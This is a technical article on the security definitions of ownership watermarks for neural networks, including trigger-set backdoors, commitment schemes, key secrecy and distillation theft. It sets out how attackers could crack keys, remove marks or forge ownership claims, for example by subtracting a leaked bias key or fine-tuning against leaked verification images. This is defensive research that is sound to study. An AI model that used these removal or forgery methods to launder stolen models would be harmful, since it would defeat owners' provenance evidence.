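# Security requirements for neural network ownership watermarks: key secrecy, resistance to cracking, and verification under attack

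## Model ownership, watermarks and security games

An ownership watermark is a secret mark that a developer puts into a trained machine-learning model to prove later that a copy came from them. The idea comes from digital media, where a picture can carry a company's logo or a text file can contain an identifying line. Researchers applied it to models once training had become expensive and companies had begun to sell, license and rent out the results. A watermark gives the owner evidence to present after a theft, for instance to a judge, but does not prevent the theft. Its value depends on how well it resists attempts to remove it or claim it as someone else's. Researchers state these requirements as security properties, using terms borrowed from cryptography.

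For watermarking, a trained model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers adjusted during training, and a fixed procedure that combines the weights with an input and returns an answer. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018), an early formal treatment of the subject, describes this with a pair of algorithms. Train produces the model as a string of bits, M. Classify takes M and an input x and returns a label, such as "dog" or "automobile". The paper's definitions, like much of the later research, cover classifiers, which are models that pick one label from a fixed list.

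### Two ways to take a model

The simple way to steal M is to copy it. An employee can take the file, an intruder can break into the server that holds it, and a customer can share it in breach of the licence. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, adds side channels, which are physical traces, such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions, that let an attacker work out what the chip is computing.

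The other way to copy a model, called model extraction, needs no access to the weights. The attacker collects unlabelled inputs of roughly the right kind, sends them to the model through its public interface, and trains a new model on the inputs and the outputs they produce. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the original the target model and the copy the substitute model, and describes attackers who reduce the number of queries by using early outputs to choose more informative later inputs. Some attackers only want a copy that solves the same task, while others want one that matches the target closely, including its errors. This difference matters here because a common kind of watermark is a set of deliberate errors.

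With large language models, training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is usually called distillation. Companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models, but they also accuse each other of doing it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described operators who extracted its models' hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption or compromising a database. Providers can make distillation harder at the interface. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimated from early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Some data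 is still harvested, and an owner who wants to prove where it went needs a watermark that passes from the original model into the copy.

A copied model file keeps its watermark unless the thief removes it, but a substitute model trained on the original's recorded answers carries the watermark only if those answers happened to teach it. In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure of earlier watermarks to this difference. They put a watermark made of abstract pictures into an image classifier, mapped which neurons responded, and found that ordinary and watermarked pictures activated separate regions. An attacker's queries look like ordinary pictures, so the substitute learns how the model responds to those and doesn't learn the watermark. The heat maps come from a single network, but the explanation is plausible, and Boenisch had also expected extraction to weaken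 watermarks even when the attacker doesn't try to remove them.

### Why a hash of the weights fails

An owner could try a hash function, which is much simpler than a watermark. It turns a string of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If the owner publishes the hash of M on the day of release, anyone who later finds a file with that hash can be confident that it is the same file.

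Changing the last digit of a single weight gives a completely different hash. Customers often change weights through fine-tuning (further training on new data), and the model still classifies about as well as before. Adi and colleagues rule out simple hashes for this reason. A hash is also useless against a substitute model, which has its own weights and possibly a different architecture. A watermark has to survive such changes, so it must be either a pattern in the weights that tolerates some disturbance or a pattern in the model's answers.

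A pattern in the weights requires white-box verification, in which the owner or a judge inspects the suspect model's weights and reads out the mark. A pattern in the answers needs only black-box verification, in which the owner sends the suspect model chosen inputs and looks only at its outputs. The same two terms also describe the thief's access to the original model. A thief who stole the whole file had white-box access, but may rent out the copy through a web interface that gives the owner only black-box access. This is a large part of why Yang and colleagues consider white-box checking often impractical and work with black-box marks.

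Watermarking a model also differs from watermarking its output. A watermark in generated text or images helps a reader decide whether a particular model produced them. An ownership watermark helps identify which developer's work a suspect model derives from.

### Trigger sets

A black-box watermark is usually a trigger set, a group of chosen inputs to which a watermarked model gives answers that an unmarked model would not. Adi and colleagues took 100 abstract images and gave each a random label from the classifier's list, such as "automobile". They then trained the network on these images together with ordinary pictures. Neural networks have more weights than their task requires, so they can memorise a hundred arbitrary cases. Security researchers call this technique a backdoor and normally consider it an attack.

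An unmarked network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, matched the random labels on 7% of the trigger images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figure was 1%. Blind guessing would give 10% and 1%. The watermarked networks matched 100% on both, and their accuracy on ordinary test pictures changed by less than half a percentage point. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger images and calculates the share of matches, called the watermark success rate. Boenisch suggests that the threshold for suspicion should be close to 1.

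The images and their labels are the owner's secret, called the marking key. The method is published, so cryptographers would assume that the thief knows it. They follow a principle set out in the nineteenth century by the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The thief would then know the training procedure and that the mark consists of a hundred abstract images with random labels, but not which images and labels. Adi and colleagues criticise two earlier proposals partly because neither aimed to defend against attackers who know the exact marking algorithm. A leaked key is harder to replace in a watermark than in ordinary encryption, where users can switch to a new key for future messages, because the owner has already trained the key into every released copy of the model.

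### Small and negligible

An attacker could guess a key correctly, and with unlimited time could try every possible key. Cryptographic definitions therefore limit the attacker's time and chance of success, and set both limits in terms of a security parameter, n. *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*, a textbook chapter by Rosulek, compares n to a knob. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In Adi and colleagues' definitions, n is also the minimum number of inputs in a trigger set.

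An attacker counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. This definition is useful because repeating an efficient attack a polynomial number of times gives another efficient attack. But it is rough, since even an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient. Boneh and Shoup (2017) warn in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that the formal terms capture the intuition "only very crudely".

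A probability f(n) is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial, meaning that for every c > 0 there is some n₀ such that f(n) < 1/nᶜ for all n ≥ n₀. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and for c = 10 the condition holds with n₀ = 59. The function 1/n⁵ approaches zero but is not negligible, because it never drops below 1/n⁶.

Suppose that an attack works one time in a thousand, whatever the value of n. A single attempt will probably fail, but a thousand independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63%, and five thousand attempts with probability above 99%. Increasing n does not help the defender, since the attacker's chance per attempt stays at 1/1,000, which is larger than 1/n once n exceeds 1,000. If the chance per attempt were 2⁻ⁿ, the probability of at least one success would still go to zero as n grows, even if the number of attempts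 grew as any polynomial in n.

The same applies to trigger sets. With ten classes and three random labels, an unrelated model matches all three with probability 1 in 1,000, which is too high to support an accusation. With 39 labels, the probability of a full match is 10⁻³⁹, slightly less than 2⁻¹²⁸. These probabilities hold for any unrelated model if the owner drew the labels at random. They may not hold if a cheat chose the labels by studying how models tend to answer.

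The definition of negligible concerns what happens as n grows, but a working system needs an actual number, and 128 bits is a usual target. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, rates a method at s bits of security if breaking it takes about 2ˢ operations. Rosulek worked out what computations of various sizes would cost at Amazon's 2018 cloud prices:

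| Processor cycles | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁰ | $3.50 |
| 2⁶⁵ | $130,000 |
| 2⁷⁵ | $130 million |
| 2⁸⁵ | $140 billion |
| 2⁹² | $20 trillion |

At the same rate, 2¹²⁸ cycles would cost about $10²⁴, and trying a key takes many cycles. Such a margin is needed partly because attacks improve. In 2017, after 2⁶³ evaluations of SHA-1, an older hash function, researchers found two inputs with the same output. Rosulek cites an estimate that this would have cost $560,000 on rented machines, or $110,000 off-peak. Barker and Roginsky (2024), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, give 112 bits as the minimum for US federal use and plan a move to 128 bits for hash functions and block ciphers (the standard building blocks of encryption) on 1 January 2031.

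### Security games

Time and luck are two parts of a definition. It also has to fix what the attacker starts with and what counts as success, and for that cryptographers write a security game. A challenger runs the honest system, and the attacker may be any efficient algorithm. For digital signatures, with which the holder of a secret key vouches for messages, Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, gives a game that runs like this:

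1. The challenger generates a secret signing key and a public verification key, and hands the attacker the verification key.
2. The attacker requests signatures on messages of its own choosing, and the challenger supplies them.
3. The attacker outputs a message and a signature. It wins if the signature passes verification and the message is not one that it asked about in step 2.

The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. This includes attackers using methods nobody has thought of yet, so the requirement is much stronger than resisting a list of known attacks. Each step of the game affects what the definition guarantees. Without step 2, for example, the attacker never sees a genuine signature, so the property is easier to satisfy but guarantees less.

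Watermark games have the same structure. The challenger trains a model, marks it and gives it to the attacker, perhaps with additional data. The last line of the game defines whether the attacker wins by removing the mark, forging a claim or recovering the key. In some games, such as those where the attacker must identify which of two models is marked, blind guessing wins half the time. The definition then requires that the attacker's chance of winning exceed one half by at most a negligible amount.

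### Commitments and proofs by reduction

If an owner waits for a dispute before naming the trigger images, others may suspect that the owner made them up. But publishing the images early would reveal them to a thief. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope, letting the owner fix the choice of images early without revealing them. The algorithm Com takes a value x and a random string r and outputs c, which the owner publishes. Later the owner reveals x and r, and anyone can run Open(c, x, r), which returns 1 if they match c. The scheme is hiding if no efficient attacker can tell from c what x is. It is binding if nobody, including the owner, can find a second pair that opens the same c, except with negligible probability.

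A simple version hashes x and r together. Opening one envelope in two different ways would require two inputs with the same hash, which are infeasible to find if the hash function is good. The random string r keeps x hidden. Without it, anyone could work out which of ten labels an envelope contains by hashing all ten and comparing. Adi and colleagues require a stronger form of hiding, called statistical hiding, in which even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns almost nothing from c.

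Cryptographers can seldom prove outright that no efficient attack on a scheme exists. Instead, they prove a conditional claim by reduction, which Hirsch (2025), in *Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, describes roughly as showing that whoever breaks the scheme with some probability can break one of its components with a related probability. Adi and colleagues use such an argument against forgers. Suppose that a forger, given a marked model and the owner's published envelopes, can produce contents that open them all. An attacker on the commitment scheme can replace the owner's first envelope with a fresh envelope c and run the forger. Because envelopes hide their contents, the forger behaves as it would have without the swap and returns an opening for c. But c reveals almost nothing about its contents, so the value the forger found is almost certainly not the one originally sealed inside.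 Envelope c then has two openings, which means the commitment scheme is not binding. Therefore, if the scheme is binding, no efficient forger of this kind exists.

A reduction must run efficiently to prove anything about efficient attackers, and its conclusion is only as well supported as the assumption it relies on. For commitments, that assumption can be about hash functions, which cryptanalysts have spent years attacking. For watermark removal, the assumption is about how retraining affects a neural network, and Adi and colleagues support it with experiments.

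## The three algorithms and the two keys

Adi and colleagues divide watermarking into three algorithms. The owner runs the first two before releasing the model, and a judge runs the third if a suspicious copy turns up.

- KeyGen() outputs two keys, a secret marking key mk and a public verification key vk.
- Mark(M, mk) takes a trained model M and the marking key, and outputs a marked model M̂.
- Verify(mk, vk, M) takes both keys and a suspect model, and outputs 1 if it finds the watermark and 0 otherwise.

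The judge needs both vk and the secret key to test a model, unlike in the digital signature schemes that the names suggest, where anyone with the public key can check a signature. Adi and colleagues accept this requirement because they have in mind a court or some other trusted third party as the judge.

Their definitions also refer to an honest run of the protocol, which they call MModel. It trains M, runs KeyGen and then Mark, and outputs M, M̂, mk and vk.

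### Correctness and functionality preservation

A scheme is correct if verification always succeeds after an honest run:

Pr[Verify(mk, vk, M̂) = 1] = 1.

Verification must always succeed when an owner follows the protocol and tests an unaltered copy. This requirement is weak on its own, because a Verify that outputs 1 for every model meets it. Boenisch makes the same point about reliability, an informal requirement that verification miss few stolen copies. A procedure that reports every model as stolen is reliable, but it also accuses every honest developer. Adi and colleagues exclude such procedures with two further properties, non-trivial ownership and unforgeability, which limit false claims. Another property, unremovability, covers thieves who alter the model.

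Functionality preservation requires the marked model to be as accurate as the unmarked one. To state it, Adi and colleagues introduce a ground-truth function f, which gives each input the label that a human would give it. Some inputs have no sensible label. For an abstract picture shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, f returns the symbol ⊥, meaning "undefined". D̄ is the set of inputs that do have a label, and the requirement is

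Pr[Classify(M, x) = f(x)] ≈ Pr[Classify(M̂, x) = f(x)] for x drawn from D̄.

The definition does not quantify "≈", but the proof bounds the error. If the marked model errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs outside the trigger set in D̄, the set of labelled inputs, its total error on D̄ is at most ε + n/|D̄|, even if it gets all n trigger inputs wrong. With n = 128 and |D̄| = 2¹²⁸, the trigger set adds at most 2⁻¹²¹ to the error. Abstract trigger images add no error because they lie outside D̄.

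This argument assumes that marking leaves the model accurate on all other inputs, and the support for that is experimental. For training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Adi and colleagues tried mixing two, four and eight trigger images into each batch of 100 ordinary pictures, and settled on two. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the unmarked network classified 66.64% of test pictures correctly and the marked one 66.51%. The marked network matched all of the trigger labels, while the unmarked one matched none.

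Mark can add the trigger images to the training data and either continue training a finished model or train a new one from scratch. The definitions allow both, and neither noticeably reduced accuracy in the CIFAR tests.

### Sealing the trigger set

The construction needs a trigger set T, a list T_L of wrong labels for it, and the commitment scheme (Com, Open) introduced earlier. KeyGen works as follows:

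1. Sample n trigger inputs t₁, …, tₙ and a wrong label for each.
2. Draw 2n random strings, one for every input and one for every label, and use them to seal each input and each label in its own commitment.
3. Output mk, which consists of the inputs, the labels and the random strings, and vk, which consists of the 2n commitments.

With 100 trigger images and 32-byte commitments, vk is a 6,400-byte file that the owner can post anywhere. The owner keeps the marking key, which is larger, around 300 kilobytes for small CIFAR images.

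Mark trains the model to answer with the wrong labels on the trigger inputs. It makes no use of the random strings, which matter only when somebody has to open the commitments. Verify then makes three checks:

1. Every label in mk differs from the ground truth.
2. Every commitment in vk opens to the corresponding input or label in mk.
3. The suspect model gives the committed label on all but at most ε|T| of the trigger inputs.

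The first check prevents a cheat from sealing a hundred photographs of dogs with the label "dog" and then claiming to own any competent classifier. The second prevents the cheat from waiting for a rival's model, finding pictures that it misclassifies, and presenting those. The third check ties the claim to this particular model. Its tolerance ε is the classifier's own error rate. One of the paper's marked CIFAR-10 networks classified 93.65% of test pictures correctly, so ε is about 0.06, and a suspect model may miss six of 100 trigger images and still count as a copy.

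The first check is hard to automate because it needs f, which stands for human judgement, so somebody has to look at the pictures. The check is trivial for abstract images, because their true label is ⊥ and any real label differs from it.

Correctness follows almost directly from the definition of a backdoor. KeyGen chooses wrong labels and seals them correctly, so the first two checks pass. Adi and colleagues define a backdoored model as one whose output differs from the assigned label on a random trigger input with probability at most ε. Over a finite trigger set T, that means at most ε|T| misses, which is the number the third check allows. Training could fail to meet this standard in practice, but the networks Adi and colleagues trained learned all 100 labels.

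Their main theorem covers the other properties too. It assumes a commitment scheme and a "strong" backdooring method, and it requires D̄ to grow faster than any polynomial in n. "Strong" means that trigger sets have at least n inputs, that two independently drawn sets almost never overlap, and that an attacker who doesn't know the trigger set cannot train the backdoor away with little computation. The last condition comes close to assuming unremovability, and it is the most doubtful part of the theorem. Under these assumptions, the three algorithms form a *privately verifiable* watermark. Whoever runs Verify learns mk and could use it to retrain a copy without the mark, so the judge has to be honest and discreet. Adi and colleagues also sketch a version in which the owner proves the claim without revealing the key.

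### When the owner must publish

Verify's three checks don't establish when a key was made, so they don't stop a cheat from fitting a key to somebody else's finished model, committing to it and then presenting it as proof of ownership. Adi and colleagues therefore add, as an implementation detail, that vk must be public before anyone uses Verify, for instance on a time-stamped bulletin board such as a blockchain.

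*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) marks spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange pulses over time. Its key consists of a secret input, a list of neurons and moments at which to read them, and a bit for each reading. The researchers attacked their own scheme and found that a claimant who could inspect a model's internal states could choose a key that already matched them and passed the test. Their remedy is a SHA-256 hash that the owner has time-stamped before release. It covers the key, the owner's identity, a release number and a hash of the exact model file. The scheme adds no separate random string to hide these contents, since the key itself contains at least 128 random bits.

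In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rewrite the scheme of Adi and colleagues as instructions for a judge, adding two checks. The judge runs the trigger set on the accuser's model as well as the suspect's, and if the suspect has also registered a commitment, the judge compares the dates of the two commitments. Liu and colleagues say that most published schemes don't mention a time stamp, naming *DAWN* (2019) as the exception, and that some have no commitments at all.

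The gap may exist because the experiments that made trigger sets popular don't involve commitments. Adi and colleagues' own experimental chapter treats the images alone as the marking key. *SoK* (2021), a survey of watermarks for image classifiers, describes their scheme as having a single "secret watermarking key", so someone who learned the method there would not know that it also has a public key.

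### How DeepTracer builds its keys

Yang and colleagues keep the names KeyGen, Mark and Verify, and also use a marking key, Mk, and a verification key, Vk. But they want the watermark to carry over to substitute models, so their trigger images must resemble the queries a thief would send. Each image is a collage of four ordinary photographs.

The owner first chooses four source classes to take photographs from. An unmarked model for the same task converts each training picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the owner averages these over each class. K-means, a standard clustering method, sorts the class averages into four groups, and the class nearest the centre of each group becomes a source class. For CIFAR-10, the source classes were airplane, cat, horse and truck. The owner then shrinks one picture from each source class to a quarter of its size and fits the four into one picture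 of the normal size.

All collages get the same target label. To choose it, Yang and colleagues run the collages through the unmarked model and pick the class with the lowest average probability, which was frog on CIFAR-10. An independently trained model is therefore unlikely to label the collages "frog" by accident.

The choice of source classes and the number used both affect how much of the watermark survives theft. Compared with random selection, choosing classes by clustering raised the watermark success rate on stolen models by 9.35% and lowered it on unmarked models by 4.39%. With two, four, six and eight source classes, the success rates on a stolen CIFAR-10 model were 92.12%, 94.61%, 93.75% and 81.84%. Using more classes covers more of the thief's queries, but makes each photograph smaller and blurrier.

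Collages made from training pictures, together with the target label, form Mk. Mark trains the model on them alongside the ordinary data, at 1% of the training set for the first 100 passes and 10% for the next 100. The training objective is a sum of three penalties,

L = L_pri + λ₁L_wm + λ₂L_cpl,

where L_pri counts against mistakes on ordinary pictures and L_wm against collages that the model doesn't call frogs. The coupling term L_cpl is smaller when the model's outputs for one label lie close together and those for different labels lie far apart, so that collages end up near real frogs. Without it, the success rate on a stolen model fell from 94.61% to 82.30%.

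Vk consists of other collages, made from test pictures that the model has not trained on. Yang and colleagues select them by simulating the theft. They query the marked model with pictures from TinyImageNet, a public collection, and train a substitute model on the outputs. They first keep the collages that both the marked model and the substitute classify as a frog and the unmarked model does not. From these, they then keep the 2,000 on which the substitute is most confident. The first step raised the success rate on the stolen model from 94.61% to 95.86%, and the second raised it to 98.75%.

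To test a suspect model, the verifier sends it the 2,000 collages and counts how many it classifies as "frog". Verify outputs 1 if the count exceeds 400, or 20%. Yang and colleagues chose this threshold after testing many marked and unmarked models. It is far more lenient than Adi and colleagues' rule, which allows a suspect model only about six errors in 100. Substitute models learn the watermark indirectly and often imperfectly, so a strict threshold would miss many of them.

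The formal summary of the protocol mistakenly follows Adi and colleagues in placing KeyGen first, to produce Mk and Vk together, and Mark second. Selecting Vk requires the marked model's outputs, so Vk cannot exist until Mark has finished. An owner who wants to seal Vk in a commitment can do so before release, but not before training ends.

### DeepTracer's four properties

Yang and colleagues require four things of a black-box watermark. In their notation, f_w is the marked model, f_h is an unmarked model, and V_h is a verification set built from a different trigger pattern.

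- Correctness: P[Verify(f_w, Vk) = 1] = 1.
- Uniqueness: P[Verify(f_h, Vk) = 1] ≈ 0 and P[Verify(f_w, V_h) = 1] ≈ 0.
- Security: P[Mk ← Crack(f_w)] ≈ 0, where Crack is the attacker's attempt to work out the marking key from the marked model and whatever else the attacker partly knows.
- Robustness: Verify(f′_w, Vk) = 1 for f′_w = Attack(f_w), and Verify(f_w, V′k) = 1 for V′k = Attack(Vk). The first half concerns changes to the model, and the second concerns changes to the test pictures.

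Correctness has the same form as in the 2018 definitions, and the selection step guarantees it. Vk contains only collages that the marked model already classified as frogs, so an unaltered copy scores 100%. Yang and colleagues instead argue that correctness holds because enough training brings the model's outputs to the target label, but the selection step gives a better reason.

The selection also guarantees that the unmarked model used in it scores 0%, so that score is not evidence of uniqueness. Testing uniqueness requires models that were not used to choose the pictures. Yang and colleagues tested some, including networks with similar watermarks, and the highest average success rate was 7.64%.

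The "≈ 0" in DeepTracer's formulas is a weaker condition than it looks. Adi and colleagues require probabilities that are negligible in a security parameter, but DeepTracer has no such parameter, and its formulas don't limit the attacker's time. In a worked example with ten classes, Yang and colleagues count a 1 in 210 chance of cracking the key as negligible.

The formula for robustness omits a necessary condition, that the model remains useful after the attack. Without it, the formula covers an attacker who sets every weight to zero, and no watermark survives that. The accompanying text includes the condition, much as the 2018 game for unremovability does.

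The list does not require the marked model to stay accurate. This omission matters because a broken model that answers "frog" to everything would satisfy correctness perfectly if "frog" were the single target label. Random labels give some protection, since no constant answer can match them all. Yang and colleagues do measure accuracy, under the name harmlessness. It changed by −0.06 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), +0.28 on CIFAR-10 and −0.95 on CIFAR-100. For three networks on ImageNet, it fell by between 0.45 and 1.78 points. The scheme therefore preserves accuracy reasonably well.

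Boenisch's informal list includes the missing item, which it calls fidelity. It also uses "secrecy" to mean that an outsider cannot tell whether a model has a watermark, a requirement that neither set of definitions includes. DeepTracer's "security" is different because it concerns recovering the key, and a thief might detect a watermark without being able to recover the key.

### What "verification key" means

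In the scheme of Adi and colleagues, the verification key vk consists of cryptographic commitments that hide the test images and their labels. The attacker receives vk at the start of the unforgeability and unremovability games, and the security proofs rely on vk being useless to the attacker in those games. DeepTracer's Vk contains the test images themselves, so it most closely resembles the marking key mk in the older scheme.

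Publishing Vk would reveal the watermark. Anyone who looked at a few of the collages would see an airplane, a cat, a horse and a truck, and could get the label by querying the marked model once. They could then make more pictures of the kind in Mk. The formula for security doesn't cover this danger, because it covers only attackers who try to get Mk from the model without having Vk.

The two kinds of trigger set also differ in how much a leaked example reveals. Adi and colleagues drew images and labels at random so that an attacker who saw some of them would learn nothing about the rest. Their network has memorised a hundred unrelated image-label pairs, whereas a DeepTracer model has learned one rule, that a collage of four particular classes is a frog. This is why it correctly classifies test collages it has never seen, and also why one leaked example exposes much of the rule.

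Some experiments indicate how much the leak would weaken the watermark. Yang and colleagues let an attacker fine-tune a stolen CIFAR-10 model on collages with random labels. When the attacker knew only that the trigger pictures combined four classes, the watermark success rate settled above 40%. When the attacker also knew which four, it fell to 27.10%, about seven points above the threshold. They present this as a success for the watermark, which it is by their threshold. But none of their attackers had Vk, which contains 2,000 chosen pictures. An attacker with Vk could train directly against the pictures the verifier would use, which would probably push the success rate below the threshold.

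Vk can't stay secret forever either, at least with black-box tests, because the verifier has to send the collages to the suspect model, and whoever operates that model can record them. The same is true of the trigger images of Adi and colleagues, so an owner using either scheme should expect a test to make the key less secret.

An owner could still combine the two designs by publishing a commitment to Vk before release and keeping the pictures private until a dispute. The commitment would also have to cover the verification threshold, or a claimant whose pictures score 15% on a rival's model could say afterwards that the threshold had always been 10%. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), on networks that process graphs, recommends committing to the threshold and the decoding procedure along with the key. Yang and colleagues do not describe any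 commitment.

Other papers use "public key" for watermarks in still other senses. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020), which treats watermarks for programs in general, uses a marking key mk and a public extraction key xk. Anyone who has xk can read the hidden message out of a program. A reader used to signatures would expect a public key to work this way, but Adi and colleagues' vk can't be used to extract a message.

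Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, put a signature-verification key inside the model. A small circuit runs next to the classifier and checks each input for a hidden valid signature. If it finds one, it replaces the classifier's answer with a prearranged wrong label. The owner keeps the signing key and gives an auditor some signed trigger pictures. Fine-tuning the classifier doesn't weaken the mark, because the mark isn't in the classifier's weights. For the same reason, a thief who has the whole file might be able to cut the circuit out. Ngo and colleagues claim protection only against attackers with black-box access, and they concede that a substitute model won't inherit the mark.

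### One secret key

Some schemes use only one key. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme for language models whose weights anyone can download. Its Setup algorithm outputs a secret key sk, which Watermark uses to mark the model and Detect uses to look for the mark.

The key, Δ, is a list of small random numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model can produce. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model's last layer computes a score for every token, and part of that score is a constant called the bias. The Watermark algorithm adds each number in Δ to the bias of its token. Raising a token's bias by 0.4 makes that token e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as likely relative to a token whose bias has not changed.

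The owner can detect the mark from a model's weights or from its text alone. With the weights, the owner subtracts the original biases x from the suspect's biases c and computes the inner product (c − x)·Δ. For an untouched copy, c − x equals Δ, so with m tokens the result is about σ²m. For an unrelated model, it should be near zero. With only text, the owner adds up the entries of Δ for all the distinct tokens in it. Marked models favour tokens with positive entries, so the sum tends to be high. This test requires the key but not the original weights.

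Detection from text is statistical, so it could not reach the success probability of exactly 1 that the other two schemes require. The text detector caught at least 80% of marked responses of about 300 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, when σ was 0.5 or more, at false alarm rates of 1% and 5%.

Christ and colleagues define two properties, unremovability and soundness. Unremovability means that any efficient attacker has at most a negligible probability of turning the marked model into an unmarked one of acceptable quality. This includes ordinary correctness, because Detect must succeed even if the attacker returns the model unchanged. Soundness means that for any fixed model, a freshly drawn key has a negligible probability of detecting a watermark in it.

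The watermark's security depends on keeping Δ private. A thief who has this key can subtract it from the biases and recover the original model exactly, without retraining. The original biases are just as sensitive, since subtracting them from the marked ones gives Δ. Riaño and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. Besides the key, the owner in their scheme must keep the last version of the model from before marking, and their robustness claims assume that no attacker has that version.

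Soundness covers a model that existed before the owner drew the key, but it does not stop a dishonest claimant from taking any public model with biases c, inventing a list Δ′, and saying that the original biases were c − Δ′. The inner product is then as high as in a genuine case. The weight test is therefore good enough for an owner who wants to know whether a model is theirs, but it would need a dated commitment before it could persuade a judge. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) gives a partial remedy for another single-key scheme. In that scheme, the embedded bits must equal the hash of a secret matrix, so a dishonest claimant who reads some bits out of a model still has to find a matrix that hashes to them.

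The table compares the three main schemes.

| Scheme | Secret material, held by the owner | Public material | When others see the secret | Required properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | mk: trigger inputs, wrong labels, random strings | vk: commitments, posted before any dispute | The judge sees mk during Verify, and the suspect model receives the trigger inputs | Correctness, functionality preservation, non-trivial ownership, unforgeability, unremovability |
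| Yang and colleagues | Mk: training collages and target label; Vk: 2,000 selected test collages | None | The verifier uses Vk, and the suspect model receives its pictures; Mk can stay private | Correctness, uniqueness, security, robustness |
| Christ and colleagues | sk: changes to the biases; also the original biases | None | Never, if the owner runs Detect; otherwise whoever runs it sees sk | Unremovability, soundness |

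## Secrecy of the marking key

DeepTracer's requirement that nobody can crack the marking key is

P[Mk ← Crack(f_w)] ≈ 0.

This looks like the end of a security game's definition without the earlier parts. Yang and colleagues allow the attacker "partial known information" besides the model, but don't specify what it is or how many guesses the attacker may make. They argue for key secrecy by counting the keys an attacker would have to choose from, but whether that argument works depends on the missing details.

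### The cracking game

A complete game could run like this:

1. The challenger trains a model, generates Mk and uses it to produce the marked model f_w.
2. The attacker receives f_w, either as a file or through an interface that answers at most q queries. It also knows the marking method, the list of classes and any verification key that the owner has published, and it has ordinary pictures of each class.
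3. The attacker builds test inputs from its guesses, runs them through f_w and uses the answers to choose further guesses.
4. The attacker outputs a key Mk′ and wins if Mk′ meets the success condition.

The key is secret if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. Step 2 gives the attacker little beyond what Yang and colleagues already allow. Their attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training data, but it can query the model and knows the task, which is usually enough to list the classes.

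The condition for a successful attack is harder to choose. *A secure blind watermarking scheme based on DCT domain* (2017), which covers image watermarks, distinguishes attackers who obtain the whole key, part of it, or an equivalent key. For DeepTracer, exact recovery is the wrong test. Mk consists of thousands of collages made from the owner's training photographs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so four source classes in fixed positions allow 5,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, different collages, and no attacker will reproduce the ones in Mk. But an attacker who knows the four classes and the layout can make new collages from other photographs, and the model will classify those as frogs too. Yang and colleagues in effect use this looser test in their proof, which counts the attacker as successful once it has the right four classes.

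### Equivalent and partial keys

Bas and Furon (2012), in *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes*, define equivalent keys for marks in media files. Suppose that the owner marks files with a key k. Another key k′ is equivalent to k, at reliability 1 − ε, if a detector that uses k′ misses at most a fraction ε of those files. If P is the probability that a randomly drawn key is equivalent to the owner's, the effective key length is

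ℓ = −log₂ P.

One of their examples is a method that hides a bit by rounding a number to one of two interleaved grids, with a secret shift of the grids as the key. An attacker who guesses the shift to within a quarter of a grid step can read the bit, and a random guess is that close half the time. The effective key length is therefore one bit, even if the owner computed the shift from a 128-bit random seed. Their poster *Are 128 Bits Long Keys Possible in Watermarking?* (2012) makes the general point that the length of the seed doesn't determine the effective key length.

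The seed used to generate a key sets an upper limit on the key's effective length. For the watermark in BOWS-2, an international watermark-breaking contest, Bas and Furon estimated from the geometry of the detector that a random guess at the key would succeed less than once in 2¹⁰⁵⁰ attempts. But the program generated the key from a 128-bit seed, and an attacker could search the possible seeds, so they put the effective length at 128 bits.

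For models, a natural translation is that the marked model must give the watermark's label to trigger inputs built from Mk′. Independently trained models must also give those inputs a different label. Otherwise, ordinary frog photographs would count as a cracked key when the watermark's label is "frog".

*Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (Wang, 2026) watermarks models that turn random noise into an image step by step. At each step the model outputs a velocity, the direction and speed of the next move, and the watermark adds a small component along a secret direction. The key consists of a matrix P and a list of codewords, and the secret direction is the product of P and one codeword. Rotating P and applying the opposite rotation to the codewords leaves every product unchanged, so an attacker cannot tell from the model which of infinitely many equivalent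 keys the owner holds. This gives no protection, because any of these keys can be used to read the watermark equally well.

Partial recovery of a key needs to be compared with random guessing, since a random guess at one of DeepTracer's source classes on CIFAR-10 is right 40% of the time. How much part of a key helps an attacker depends on the scheme. *Confidential Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) describes an attack on PRCMark, a watermark for generated images, in which an attacker with part of the secret key can decode the hidden message about as accurately as someone with the whole key.

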